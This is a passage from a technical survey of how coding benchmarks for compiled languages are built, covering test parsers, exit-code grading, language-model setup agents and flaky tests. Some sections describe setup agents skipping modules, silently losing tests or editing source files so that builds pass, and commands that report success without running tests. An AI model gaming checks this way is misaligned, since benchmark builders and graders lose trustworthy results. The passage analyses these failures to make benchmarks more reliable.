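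If a pull request has no other tests, the builders drop it at the start because it seems to have no tests. A pull request that changes both kinds of tests causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose the developers of `codec` also add a unit test, `counts_missing`, to `src/lib.rs`. The test does not exist in the first two runs and passes in the third, so it looks like any other none-to-pass test.

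During grading, the system's patch replaces the fix patch, which removes `counts_missing`. Because a missing test counts as failed, a system can resolve the issue only if it happens to write a passing test with the same name in the same module. The usual check does not catch this problem, because the gold patch contains the test and passes.

The builder can detect these tests by applying both patches, deleting the inline tests that the fix added or changed, and running the suite again. Any listed test that is missing from this run comes only from the fix patch and should not be on the list. The builder can't copy the developers' version of the file into the repository, because that would overwrite the system's work with the official solution. Moving only the test module into the test patch is better, although the patch may not apply cleanly if the system has edited the same lines.

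Badertdinov and colleagues flag tasks in which a file in the fix patch contains test code, so users can exclude them. Their path rule, a case-insensitive search for "test", "tests", "testing" or "e2e", can also misclassify non-test files as tests. If the rule accepts a match anywhere in the path, it assigns `src/attestation.rs` to the test patch, and the harness would then supply part of the developers' fix.

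Rust also accounted for most of the issues that Kusama and colleagues removed during validation. They required each issue to have at least one fail-to-pass reference test, required all reference tests to pass after the fix, and excluded issues whose outcomes they could not evaluate reliably. This removed 169 of 2,132 issues, including 119 of the 239 in Rust but only three of the 129 in C++. They do not break down the reasons by language. Inline tests are a plausible cause of the Rust removals because they are hard to separate from the fix, but they may not be the only one.

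### From test output to statuses

The log parser has to find each test's name and result in output that developers designed for people to read. The common test runners differ in what they print and in what one result covers:

| Test runner | Line for a passing test | What one result covers | What the parser can easily lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cargo test` | `test parse::empty ... ok` | One test function | The test program, which Cargo prints on a separate line |
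| `go test -v` | `--- PASS: TestEmpty (0.00s)` | One test function or subtest | The package, which follows after its tests |
| CTest | `3/9 Test #3: format-test ... Passed` | Whatever the project registers, often a whole program | The individual tests in that program |
| GoogleTest | `[       OK ] FormatTest.Empty (0 ms)` | One test | Tests that did not run because an earlier one crashed |
| Catch2 | None by default | One test case | The names of all passing tests |

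In Rust and Go, the main difficulty is telling apart tests with the same name, so the parser also has to record each test's program or package. Go's `-json` option includes the package name in every result. Cargo prints program names and test results on different output streams, so the harness has to capture both in the right order. The harness also has to use `--no-fail-fast`, as the Dockerfile in the previous section does, because otherwise Cargo stops after the first test program with a failure and the tests in the remaining programs have no results.

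Cargo adds "should panic" after the name of a Rust test that should crash, so a simple pattern that expects names without spaces misses the test. Cargo also runs the examples in a library's documentation as tests. Their names contain a line number, which changes if a patch adds a line above the example.

For C and C++, the choice of parser determines what counts as a test. fmt uses both CTest and GoogleTest, so a harness can record one result per program or one per test. *Multi-SWE-bench* lists about 19 tests for the average fmt task, while Kabir's median is 43, even though he runs only the relevant tests. *Multi-SWE-bench* therefore seems to count programs, and Kabir's benchmark individual tests.

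When each program gives only one result, a test that fails even with the developers' fix makes the whole program fail in every run. If the program has 40 tests, one such test prevents the other 39 from contributing to the grade.

GoogleTest prints a line when a test starts and another when it ends. If the program crashes during a test, the second line is missing, and the parser should record a failure. Catch2 names only failing tests by default, so the test command has to select a more detailed format, such as JUnit XML, which the Java tools in the earlier section also use.

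Badertdinov and colleagues request such reports where the test runner supports them, for example in Scala, where the order and names of tests in the console output can vary between runs. Their pipeline also has a language model write a parser for each repository, based on logs from a task whose tests ran without infrastructure errors. If the parser fails on other logs, the model tries again, up to five times. One or two parsers are enough for most repositories, but some ecosystems need more specialized ones, such as C and C++, where projects use different test runners. The model starts from logs of successful runs, which may not show what a crash or a compile error looks like in that project.

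Parsing errors can change scores even in Python, where most projects use the same few test runners. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the regular expressions in SWE-bench's parser missed many test cases. With a repaired parser, they identified 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, that the original parser had wrongly labeled as passed.

### Grading by exit code

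SWE-Factory, an automated pipeline for four languages, grades by the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Zero means success, and a test command normally returns another number if any test fails. A task is valid if the command fails with the test patch alone and succeeds once the fix patch is added. The same method works for any language, without a separate parser for each test runner.

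It also avoids having to label tests that have no results. In the `codec` example, the command fails in the second run and succeeds in the third, so nobody has to decide whether the 19 older tests are fail-to-pass. But the exit code does not show why the command failed, since Cargo returns 101 both when a test fails and when the code does not compile. A failed download before the fix can therefore make a task look valid, unless the builder also checks that the tests pass on the base commit.

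Old projects often have tests that fail even with the developers' fix. A parser can leave these tests off the list, but if the builder relies on exit codes, one such test makes the exit code nonzero for every patch. The builder then has to exclude these tests from the command or select test files that contain none of them, so exit codes are less suitable for full test suites.

The opposite error occurs when a command returns zero despite failed tests. The Maven option `maven.test.failure.ignore`, which the Java Dockerfile uses to obtain results from every module, has this effect, so with exit-code grading any patch that compiles would pass. In a shell command such as `cargo test | tee log.txt`, the exit code normally comes from `tee`, which saves the output and returns zero even if the tests fail.

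A command can also succeed without running any tests. If a filter matches no test name, `cargo test` reports zero tests and exits with code 0. A C++ patch could have the same effect by removing the build-file line that registers the tests. A parser with a list of required test names would detect the missing tests.

The two methods can be combined. The documentation for SWE-bench's harness includes both a marker for the test command's exit code and a set of log parsers. It also names six JavaScript repositories, including Chart.js and ESLint, for which the harness checks only for failures and counts a listed test as passed if it is missing from the log. This is reasonable when a test runner prints only the names of failing tests, but it would be dangerous in a compiled project, where a failed build also produces a log without any failed tests.

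## Environments built by language-model agents, mid-2025 to late 2026

Building environments by hand produced 1,632 tasks for *Multi-SWE-bench* and 300 for SWE-bench Multilingual. That is enough for evaluation but hardly enough for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on many tasks and uses the test results as the reward.

A setup agent is a language model that automates this work by running commands in a container, reading the output and deciding what to try next. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system that produced 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories in C, C++, C#, Java, Go, Rust, JavaScript and TypeScript. The experiments ran on six machines over 30 days, and the model cost about $1.70 per task, or $2.68 for C and C++. Setup agents fail often, but at these prices a benchmark builder can afford many failed attempts.

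### From repository to recipe

SWE-rebench V2, the dataset of more than 32,000 tasks from the previous section, shows how a setup agent works. Badertdinov and colleagues first had a language model write base images for each language, with the compiler and common system packages. Languages with many projects have several images, such as JDK 11, 17 and 21 for Java. None of these three suits a project that builds only with JDK 8, and the agent is instructed not to include the installation of a language runtime in its results.

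The agent consists of Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open language model, and mini-SWE-agent, a small program that passes the model's commands to a shell and returns the output. It first reads the README, the contribution guidelines, build files such as `Cargo.toml` or `pom.xml`, and the continuous-integration configuration. According to its instructions, it should prefer documented commands to guesses and stop reading once it knows enough to install the project or run the tests. If the repository contains several projects, it must also find the directory with the main build file.

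It then runs one command at a time. The program returns at most 64 lines of output, each up to 500 characters, so a long compile log doesn't fill the model's context (the text it can process at once). If a command fails, the agent reads the error, changes something and tries again.

Suppose that the repository is a C++ library for reading news feeds. CMake stops because it can't find Expat, an XML library. The agent installs the package `libexpat1-dev`, and the project compiles. But `ctest` finds no tests, because this project builds them only if an option is turned on. The agent finds the option in the continuous-integration file, configures the project again and gets test results. It then saves this recipe:

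```json
{
  "install": [
    "apt-get update -qq",
    "apt-get install -y -qq libexpat1-dev",
    "cmake -S . -B build -DFEED_TESTS=ON",
    "cmake --build build"
  ],
  "test_cmd": [
    "cmake --build build && ctest --test-dir build --verbose"
  ]
}
```

The agent should record in the recipe only the commands that succeeded and were necessary. The test command has to run the whole suite and show the name of every test. If private packages or login details are required, the agent has to give up.

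Finally, Badertdinov and colleagues rerun the recorded installation and the tests, because the agent's container can include changes that are missing from the recipe. For example, if the agent copied a header file by hand without recording it, the project would compile in that container but not in one built from the recipe.

The example recipe does not pin the version of Expat, so it may still fail next year. This hardly matters for the 32,000 tasks, which come with stored images. But Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue, with installation instructions instead of images. Anyone who uses these tasks has to run the installation again and may get different package versions.

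One of the agent's instructions could also hide a failed build. It recommends adding `| tail -n 30` to noisy commands to show only the last lines "while preserving the exit code". But as with `tee` in the previous section, the exit code normally comes from `tail`, not the build, so the agent would have to notice the error in those 30 lines.

### One attempt or ten

Badertdinov and colleagues compared several setup methods on 103 repositories that people had already set up manually. They took one task per repository from SWE-bench, SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench, converted the manual setup instructions to their own format and checked that these worked on their base images. An automated setup counted as successful only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual one.

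They ran each method ten times on every repository:

| Setup method | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| Agent with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.4% | 46.1% |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 59.8% |
| Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B, shorter context | 25.8% | 58.8% |
| Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B, longest context | 27.1% | 62.7% |

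In the fixed sequence, a model reads a predefined list of files, writes the commands and revises them after seeing the error logs. It can't open other files or test ideas in the shell, as an agent can. This freedom seems to matter more than model size, because the agent with the small model did better than the fixed sequence with the large one. Increasing the context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) added little in a single attempt.

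Repeated attempts helped the agents a great deal, but less than they would have if all the repositories had been equally difficult. With an independent 27.1% chance of success each time, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.271)¹⁰ ≈ 96%

The best agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 62.7% of the repositories. It failed every attempt on the rest, even though a working setup existed for each of them.

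These results provide little evidence about compiled languages because the published success rates combine all ten languages, and Python accounts for 55 of the 103 repositories. C, Go and Rust have five each, Java has four and C++ has two.

The figures for ten attempts also depend on a manual setup to identify which attempt succeeded. For a new repository, the builder can check only whether the developers' fix makes at least one failing test pass, which doesn't show whether other tests are missing. For the full dataset, Badertdinov and colleagues made only one attempt per repository to save computing time, and about 20% of the attempts succeeded.

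### New environments and reused ones

Badertdinov and colleagues work out one setup per repository, at the commit of its most recent task, and reuse it for all the repository's other tasks. This saves a great deal of agent time, but an older commit may need a different compiler or lack an option that the setup turns on. They note that trying other commits or toolchain versions could add more repositories to the dataset.

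RepoLaunch builds a new environment from scratch for every pull request. One agent reads the build files and chooses a base image from a list that includes Rust 1.70 to 1.90 and three Ubuntu releases for C and C++. A second installs the dependencies and compiles the project, and can search the web for errors. A third checks the test results and returns the project to the second agent unless most of the tests pass, including those for the core functions. The last agent extracts the commands for rebuilding and testing after a patch from the command history.

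RepoLaunch saves the agent's container as the final image, unlike SWE-rebench V2. This preserves any changes that a recipe might have missed, but also any leftover files and packages from failed attempts. Li and colleagues can reconstruct a Dockerfile from the image's layers if needed.

Other systems fall between these two approaches. SWE-Factory's environment builder, SWE-Builder, keeps a collection of working setups and reuses those from similar versions of the same repository. MEnvAgent looks for a suitable environment among those it has already built and modifies it for the new project. For a 2019 Java library, it might start with an environment that already has the right JDK and Maven versions.

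SWE-Builder also divides the work differently from RepoLaunch, using four agents. One explores the repository, another writes the Dockerfile and a third writes the test script. The fourth analyzes the results and, if something is wrong, has the others revise their work. A failed test can lead to a new Dockerfile as well as a new test command.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for systems that build test environments, with 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. The system receives the repository, the issue text and the developers' fix, and must produce a Docker environment and a test script that fails on the original code and passes with the fix. Averaged over ten language models, SWE-Builder succeeded on 30.6% of the tasks and RepoLaunch on 8.9%. The best single result was 37.7%, from SWE-Builder with DeepSeek-V3.1.

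Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Forking*, used the same benchmark to compare these systems with their own, SpecBuild. These are their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| System | Approach | Tasks submitted | Tasks solved | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | Agents working in sequence | 62.3% | 23.4% | 46 min | $4.27 |
| SWE-Builder | Four cooperating agents | 60.8% | 32.3% | 65 min | $1.44 |
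| MEnvAgent | Reuse of earlier environments | 62.0% | 46.4% | 27 min | $0.98 |
| SpecBuild | Parallel attempts | 74.9% | 58.4% | 21 min | $3.12 |

Reuse looks particularly economical here, but the saving depends on the model. With the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MEnvAgent again solved more tasks than SWE-Builder but cost about two and a half times as much per task.

SpecBuild plans several ways to build an environment, each with its own base image, toolchain version and package manager, and tries them in parallel. It returns the first environment that an agent considers complete and cancels the rest. While a slow command runs, it also predicts how the command might fail and runs a repaired version in a separate container. For the Go project frostdb, it predicted that the image lacked the Go toolchain and installed it in the second container while the original build was still running. The setup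 took 11.4 minutes, compared with 28.5 minutes when an agent had to wait for the first build to fail.

Most of the gain comes from the variety of routes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single agent solved 22.2% of the tasks. Running five independent agents in parallel raised this to 24.8%, and planning routes that differed from each other raised it to 29.9%. Adding the predicted repairs brought the success rate to 30.8% and cut the average time from 33 to 28 minutes. A single agent with the same budget as the full system reached only 25.1%. The reason may be that agents tend to keep repairing their first choice of base image when they should replace it.

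Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKSMITH*, trained a model specifically to build environments. They ran a modified version of SWE-Factory's builder on pull requests from popular repositories and kept only runs that ended in a verified success. They also discarded very long runs and those that repeatedly called the same agent, then selected more medium and hard builds than easy ones. Training on these examples raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on *Multi-Docker-Eval* from 19.5% to 39.7%, slightly above the best score among the much larger general models that Fu and colleagues had tested.

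### Which compiled languages fail most

The next table shows success rates by language for *Multi-Docker-Eval* and for a different set of 152 tasks on which Li and colleagues tested RepoLaunch. Those 152 tasks cover eight languages and come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro.

| Language | *Multi-Docker-Eval*: average of ten models with SWE-Builder | *Multi-Docker-Eval*: DockSmith | RepoLaunch: build succeeded | RepoLaunch: fail-to-pass tests extracted |
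|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 54.5% | 63.3% | 22 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| C | 27.2% | 20.0% | 13 of 16, including C++ | 12 of 16, including C++ |
| C++ | 11.4% | 15.6% | Counted with C | Counted with C |
| Rust | 15.9% | 30.0% | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Java | 10.8% | 19.0% | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Python | 37.0% | 51.3% | 33 of 42 | 27 of 42 |

Java and Rust do worse than Go in every column. Fu and colleagues attribute Go's high rate to its reproducible module system, limited use of system libraries and standard test command. C++, Java and Rust builds more often depend on system libraries and particular compiler versions, which an agent can't always infer from the repository.

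Training helped less with C than with the other compiled languages. DockSmith solved 20.0% of the C tasks, the same as the model before training, while its rate rose from 35.0% to 63.3% for Go and from 6.7% to 19.0% for Java. Experience with one C project may be less useful for the next, which may use a different build tool and system packages. A lack of examples is an unlikely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues describe Python and C/C++ as the core of their training data.

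The low rates for Java and C++ in *Multi-Docker-Eval* may also reflect the choice of projects, as each of these two languages has only four repositories. Three of the Java projects (OpenAEV, db-scheduler and FSCrawler) work with a database or a search server, which an agent may struggle to start in a single container. One of the C++ projects, LeviLamina, extends a Minecraft server and targets Windows, so it may be impossible to build and test in a Linux container. The benchmark has about eight tasks per repository, so a few such projects can lower a language's average considerably.

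#### Why the two benchmarks disagree

RepoLaunch built 120 of its own 152 tasks (79%) but solved only 9% of the tasks in *Multi-Docker-Eval*. Much of the difference comes from how the two evaluations define success. In RepoLaunch's own evaluation, a build succeeds if the regression tests can run, while *Multi-Docker-Eval* also requires a script that reproduces the issue. RepoLaunch's success rate on its own tasks falls to 98 of 152 (64%) under a similar requirement, that it also extract the fail-to-pass tests.

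The repositories differ too. People had already built all 152 tasks by hand, so a working environment was known to exist. Many of the recipes are public, and RepoLaunch's web search tool could in principle have found them. *Multi-Docker-Eval* uses less popular repositories, with 1,000 to 1,500 stars, which could be included without a successful build.

The remaining difference probably comes from the models and the software. Fu and colleagues used an adapted version of RepoLaunch and allowed its setup agent 30 steps, while Li and colleagues allowed 60. Shi and colleagues later measured 23% with GPT-5.5. On the 152 tasks, replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 5 raised the build rate from 79% to 91%. With Claude Sonnet 5, about 84% of all tasks also passed the fail-to-pass check.

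#### Timeouts, toolchains and test scripts

On *Multi-Docker-Eval*, SWE-Builder failed to produce a working Docker image for 36% of the tasks, averaged over the models. For another 18%, it built an image but no usable test script. For 13%, the script ran but passed on the unfixed code, so it did not reproduce the issue. Only 3% failed because the finished image lacked something the tests needed. According to Fu and colleagues, stronger models wrote better test scripts but hardly reduced the number of failed image builds.

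Li and colleagues classified the causes of failed builds by language when they used RepoLaunch to create new tasks from GitHub. They labeled 100 failed builds by hand and had a language model label the rest, so the percentages are approximate:

| Cause of failed build | C and C++ | Java | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or too little memory | 61.2% | 10.8% | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Agent could not compile the project | 4.8% | 21.7% | 3.6% | 16.5% |
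| Agent could not install dependencies | 5.8% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| Wrong base image | 3.9% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Agent could not run the tests | 6.8% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 15.4% |
| Source code needs changes to build | 9.7% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 17.6% |
| Other causes | 7.8% | 6.0% | 16.5% | 13.2% |

Most failed C and C++ builds ran out of time or memory. Each command had a 30-minute limit, and Li and colleagues expect that most of these projects would build with more resources. RepoLaunch built 82% of the C and C++ candidates in this experiment. If the shares in the table apply to all the failures, the rate would have been about 93% had every build that ran out of time or memory succeeded.

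Java and Rust failures more often appear to come from the toolchain. The wrong base image, missing dependencies and compilation problems account for just over half of the failed Java builds. RepoLaunch built 78% of the Java candidates and 72% of the Rust candidates.

Go had a build rate of only 72% here, despite its good results on *Multi-Docker-Eval*. A large share of the failures were timeouts, and others happened because the project needed a database, another Docker service or an access key. Go's module files don't help with any of these problems. Go is also popular for servers and cloud software, whose tests often need such services.

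Some Rust failures may be mislabeled. If an old library has no lockfile, Cargo can select dependencies that are too new for it, and the resulting error can appear to come from the source code.

### When a running build is still wrong

A setup agent has to judge for itself when an environment is ready, and its judgment is often unreliable. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, 22% of the environments that SpecBuild submitted failed the benchmark's check, as did 62% of those from RepoLaunch. Some of these failures come from a poor test script, and others from images that look ready but aren't. SpecBuild's parallel design adds a risk, because a branch that checks its environment less strictly can finish first and cancel a slower branch that would have produced a better one.

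Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026), in *EnvAgent*, wrote 2,108 checks to examine the contents of the images for 54 repositories, 33 of them from *Multi-SWE-bench*. The checks cover required files, installed tool versions, environment variables, and whether build and test commands succeed. Their multi-agent system, also called EnvAgent, produced an average of 43.5 runnable environments with four models, compared with 23.5 for the general coding tools Codex and Claude Code using the same models.

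This comparison is somewhat unfair to the general tools. The shared prompt was for a Dockerfile that opens a shell with the repository installed, and the tools finished in under 90 seconds on average. EnvAgent spent between 12 and 43 minutes repeatedly building the image and repairing errors. The difference in results probably comes more from testing the Dockerfile than from how the agents are arranged.

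EnvAgent's best configuration produced 49 runnable environments. Judging by its combined score, these earned an average of about 82% of the available points on the individual checks. Almost a fifth of what Cheng and colleagues considered necessary was missing or wrong, even though the environments built and started. They do not report the results by language.

#### Skipped modules and missing tests

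Suppose a Java project has ten modules, and one, `native`, needs a C library that the agent can't install. The agent adds a build option that excludes `native`. The other nine modules compile, and more than 90% of the project's tests pass. RepoLaunch would accept this environment under its rule that most tests must pass, unless the agent recognized that the missing tests covered a core function.

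If the developers' fix is in `native`, its tests never run and the builder discards the task. If the fix is in `parser`, the task can look sound, but if `native` depends on `parser`, an AI system could submit a patch that fixes the issue and breaks `native` without any test detecting the regression.

An agent can also lose tests without deliberately disabling them. Many C and C++ projects leave out a feature if its library is missing. For example, jq still compiles when configured without the Oniguruma library, but its regular-expression functions do not work and their tests are not run. Cheng and colleagues warn about such silently skipped tests. A builder can find them by comparing the number of tests run with the number in the project's own continuous-integration logs, if these are still available.

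Badertdinov and colleagues discourage their agent from disabling tests in two ways. The agent may save a recipe even if some tests fail, so it doesn't need to remove them to finish. The test command also can't select individual files or directories. But when they evaluated setup methods, they compared only the fail-to-pass tests, so an environment that lacked hundreds of pass-to-pass tests from other modules could still count as an exact match.

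The human checks of RepoLaunch are more encouraging. Li and colleagues examined 100 environments that had passed its verification step and found only two incomplete builds, both of which the next agent rejected. Their failure statistics are consistent with this, since problems left over from the build account for about 21% of the Rust failures in the later stage, or about 4% of all Rust builds that had passed verification. Neither the checks nor the statistics can include a missing test that both the reviewers and the agents overlooked.

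#### Edited source files

Changing the source code is the riskiest way to make a build pass, because the base commit is supposed to contain the bug. Suppose a C++ header uses `uint32_t` without including `<cstdint>`, so the project no longer compiles with GCC 13. An agent can add the missing line. This is harmless for most issues, but if the issue is that the project doesn't compile with GCC 13, the agent has already fixed it. The new test may then pass before the developers' fix is applied, in which case the task has to be discarded.

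The edit can also prevent the developers' fix from applying, as can happen with an edited `build.gradle`. An AI system working in the edited repository may produce a patch that depends on the edit and could fail in an environment built from the original commit.

Li and colleagues disabled RepoLaunch's file-editing tool for this reason, although the system built 129 of the 152 tasks with the tool and 120 without it. With the tool, more tasks also had the correct fail-to-pass tests (107, compared with 98). If the agent had often fixed the reported bugs by accident, some of these tests would have disappeared, but there is no sign of this in the totals. Even with the tool disabled, the agent can still change files through the shell.

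Badertdinov and colleagues allow edits if the agent makes them with `sed`, a command-line text editor, and records each command in the installation recipe, where readers can see what changed. However, all of a repository's tasks use the same recipe, and `sed` exits without an error even if it finds nothing to replace. An edit that makes the newest commit compile may have no effect on an older one where the same line is worded differently.

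The agent can avoid many of these edits by choosing an older compiler, passing `-Wno-error` as a build option or redirecting downloads through a settings file outside the repository. After installation, the builder can run `git diff` to list changes to tracked files, and can reject the environment if the agent has edited anything other than build configuration.

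## Flaky tests, long compiles and storage, 2025 to 2026

The same patch can pass one evaluation and fail the next, even with the right compiler and an unmodified base commit. A test may depend on how quickly a thread finishes, or the compiler may run out of memory because other tasks share the machine. Either way, the harness can record a correct patch as unresolved.

### Why the same code passes and fails

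Suppose a test for a Java message queue starts a worker thread, waits 100 milliseconds and checks that a message has arrived. The worker takes 20 milliseconds on an idle machine. If the harness is compiling seven other projects on the same processors, the worker may take 200 milliseconds, and the test fails although the queue works. Results can also vary between runs in C and C++ programs without threads, because a program that reads uninitialized memory may get zeros in one run and leftover data in the next.

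Tests can also interfere with each other. By default, Cargo runs the tests in each test program on several threads, which share environment variables and a working directory. If one test changes a variable that another reads, the result depends on which happens first. Go tests several packages at once, so two packages that use the same network port can conflict.

*Multi-SWE-bench* reduced parallelism to deal with unstable Java and C tests. The equivalent options are `--test-threads=1` for Rust's test programs and `-p 1` for Go, though the Go option also limits compilation to one package at a time. Runs take longer with less parallelism, and a change in test order can break a test that relies on a file left by an earlier test.

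Go's reproducible builds do not make its tests stable. *FlakyGuard* (2025) tested a system of the same name for repairing flaky tests on Uber's code, and chose Go, citing the rich variety of flakiness patterns there.

Network access is easier to control. The coding benchmark in *SWE-Compass* (2025) runs strictly offline, with downloads for Cargo, Maven, Gradle and Go already in the container, so a test that contacts a website fails every time instead of occasionally. Consistent failure helps only if the builder also validated the task offline. Otherwise, the test may be on the pass-to-pass list, in which case no patch can resolve the issue.

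Some tests start failing after a certain date, which repeated runs on the same day can't reveal. A container uses the host's clock, so a passing test that relies on a security certificate expiring in March 2027 will start failing once the certificate expires. A builder can look for such tests by running the suite with a later date. libfaketime can give a false date to many C programs, but usually not to Go programs, which don't get the time from the C library.

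Some tests behave consistently but have names that change between runs. If a test was named `upload_1718031600` during validation, the number will be different in the next run, and the harness will count the listed test as missing. *Multi-SWE-bench* excludes tasks with timestamps or random suffixes in their test names. It also converts all test names to lowercase, because some other names appeared in lowercase before the fix and in uppercase after it. This could merge two Java tests named `testURL` and `testUrl`, and one result might hide the other.

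In some Java projects, concurrent threads also mixed their output without separators, and the group found that fixed rules could not parse it. The XML reports from Surefire and Gradle avoid this problem.

### A small failure rate and 2,000 tests

Let n be the number of listed tests and p the probability that any one of them fails by chance. If the failures are independent, the harness rejects a correct patch with this probability:

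1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The cli/cli example in the first section has 1,997 pass-to-pass tests. If each fails once in 10,000 runs, the formula gives 1 − 0.9999¹⁹⁹⁷, or about 18%. The next table applies the formula to all listed tests in an average task from six *Multi-SWE-bench* repositories, using assumed failure rates.

| Repository | Language | Listed tests | Correct patches rejected if p = 1 in 10,000 | Correct patches rejected if p = 1 in 1,000 |
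|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastjson2 | Java | 2,265 | 20% | 90% |
| cli/cli | Go | 2,031 | 18% | 87% |
| ponyc | C | 1,388 | 13% | 75% |
| clap | Rust | 871 | 8% | 58% |
| tokio | Rust | 314 | 3% | 27% |
| fmt | C++ | 19 | 0.2% | 2% |

The figure for fmt is probably too favorable, since its 19 results seem to represent whole test programs.

Repeating the test suite a few times hardly helps against such rare failures. Five runs have a 1 − 0.9999⁵ chance, or about 0.05%, of exposing a given cli/cli test as flaky, so on average they expose about one of the 1,997 tests. The builder can remove that test, but the other 1,996 still cause a correct patch to be rejected about 18% of the time.

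Researchers who study flaky tests use many more runs. The Java dataset in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) contains only projects that could be built and run 500 times. Even 500 runs would have only about a 5% chance of exposing any one of these tests.

Repeated runs work much better if one very flaky test causes the problem. A single test that fails in 18% of runs rejects as many correct patches as the 1,997 tests together. Five runs have about a 63% chance of exposing it, and removing it solves the problem.

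Real failures are also unlikely to be independent. A busy machine can make ten timing-sensitive tests fail in the same run, which rejects one patch, whereas ten failures in separate runs could reject ten patches. When failures cluster like this, the formula overestimates the number of rejected patches for the same average failure rate.

A harness could instead rerun only the tests that fail. In the cli/cli example, a test would fail twice in a row once in 100 million attempts, and the share of rejected patches would fall from 18% to about 0.002%. But retries also make bad patches more likely to pass. If a patch introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail half the time, one retry raises the patch's chance of passing from 50% to 75%.

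### How often the pipelines repeat a run

Most of the newer pipelines run a task's tests before and after the fix. Because the code differs between these runs, they do not show whether the tests give the same result twice on the same code.

| Dataset | Validation runs of each code version |
|---|---|
| BugSwarm | 5 |
| GitBug-Java | 5, without internet access |
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | 1 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 1, after a separate check of the repository's setup |
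| RepoLaunch's tasks | 1 |
| Rust-SWE-bench | 1 |
| Longtail-SWE | At least 2 |

GitBug-Java's five runs eliminated 29% of the candidates that reached this step. That figure includes candidates that needed the network, so it is not a flakiness rate for Java, but it suggests how many candidates a stricter check can remove.

When each version is run only once, random failures can remove sound tasks and keep bad ones. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, a random failure after the fix looks like a regression, and such failures would remove about 18% of sound cli/cli candidates under the assumptions above. If an unrelated test fails randomly in the earlier run, it appears to be fail-to-pass, so a candidate whose new tests don't check the fix could stay in the dataset.

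*Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduced Rust-SWE-bench, a set of 500 tasks from 34 repositories. Its validation counts compilation errors as test failures. This keeps tasks in which a new test uses an undefined name but also makes temporary build failures more harmful. If the compiler runs out of memory in the first run and succeeds in the second, every test appears to be fail-to-pass. A manual review reduced the 1,040 candidates to 500 and may have caught such cases.

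In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) describe a procedure with more repeated checks for 202 tasks in 13 less common languages, including Kotlin, Scala, Swift and Haskell. They install, build and test each project again in a clean container, with and without the fix. They then make an image for the task, repeat the checks inside it and compare the results with the saved lists of tests.

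They also saved 5,688 patches that AI systems had written for an earlier version of the set. After correcting errors in how the harness applied patches and parsed test output, they graded these patches again. Regrading requires computing time for the builds but no new calls to a language model.

Grading the same patch several times can also show whether results vary because of the tests or because of the AI system. Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 89% of the Longtail-SWE tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 74% in all three. Most of this difference probably comes from the model writing different patches. Regrading each patch would show how much comes from the tests.

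### Developers' fixes that fail

Submitting the developers' own fixes is a simple way to measure how well a finished benchmark works on a new machine. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how AI systems search code, did this for part of SWE-PolyBench, and only 267 of 303 fixes (88.1%) passed at first.

The study's rules, fixed in advance, allowed changes to the host machine but not to the grader or its time limits. With fewer tasks running in parallel and one retry, 280 fixes (92.4%) passed. Thirteen of the 36 failures disappeared without any change to the code or the tests. The study attributes the failures in RocketMQ, a Java messaging system, to flaky Maven builds or a lack of memory.

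The other causes included a download server that no longer existed and a parser that did not recognize passing JavaScript tests. A smaller share of fixes was valid in a later batch, 62 of 103, partly because some images failed to build. In total, 342 of 406 fixes passed, so a system that submitted the developers' fix every time would have scored about 84%. The study does not give the rates by language, and SWE-PolyBench has no Rust, Go, C or C++ tasks.

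*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports similar problems from a rerun of the developers' tests for the Java tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench* and SWE-PolyBench. For some tasks, the tests passed on both the faulty and the fixed code. For others, the tests the developers added or changed did not go from failing to passing. The first pattern could result from a random failure during validation or from a difference in how the two harnesses select and run tests.

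### The cost of another build

Every check in a compiled project includes at least part of a build. *Multi-SWE-bench* had 2,456 candidates before manual review, and each needed three runs of the full test suite, or 7,368 runs in total. The paper then evaluated nine models, each with three agents, on 1,632 issues. That makes 44,064 attempts, and the harness has to build the code for each one that produces a patch.

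If a build and its tests take five minutes, the validation runs need 614 hours on one machine and the evaluations need 3,672. A minute saved on each build saves much more time in evaluation than in construction. Reinforcement learning takes even more machine time because the system being trained attempts each task many times. According to SWE-bench, SWE-bench Multilingual has only 300 tasks so that evaluations run quickly.

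Automated construction also uses compute on failed attempts. Li and colleagues ran all their RepoLaunch experiments on three 96-core Linux machines and three Windows machines. Their Linux task creation covered 3,320 candidates. If the Linux machines had run at full capacity for all 30 days, they would have used about 62 core-hours per candidate. The true figure is lower because the same machines ran other experiments and must have spent some time waiting for the language model.

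Their failure statistics also show which languages put the most pressure on time and memory. Combining the number of failed builds with the causes they identified gives these approximate losses:

| Language | Candidates | Failed builds | Lost to timeouts or too little memory, as a share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 997 | 175 | 11% |
| Go | 300 | 83 | 10% |
| Rust | 585 | 163 | 6% |
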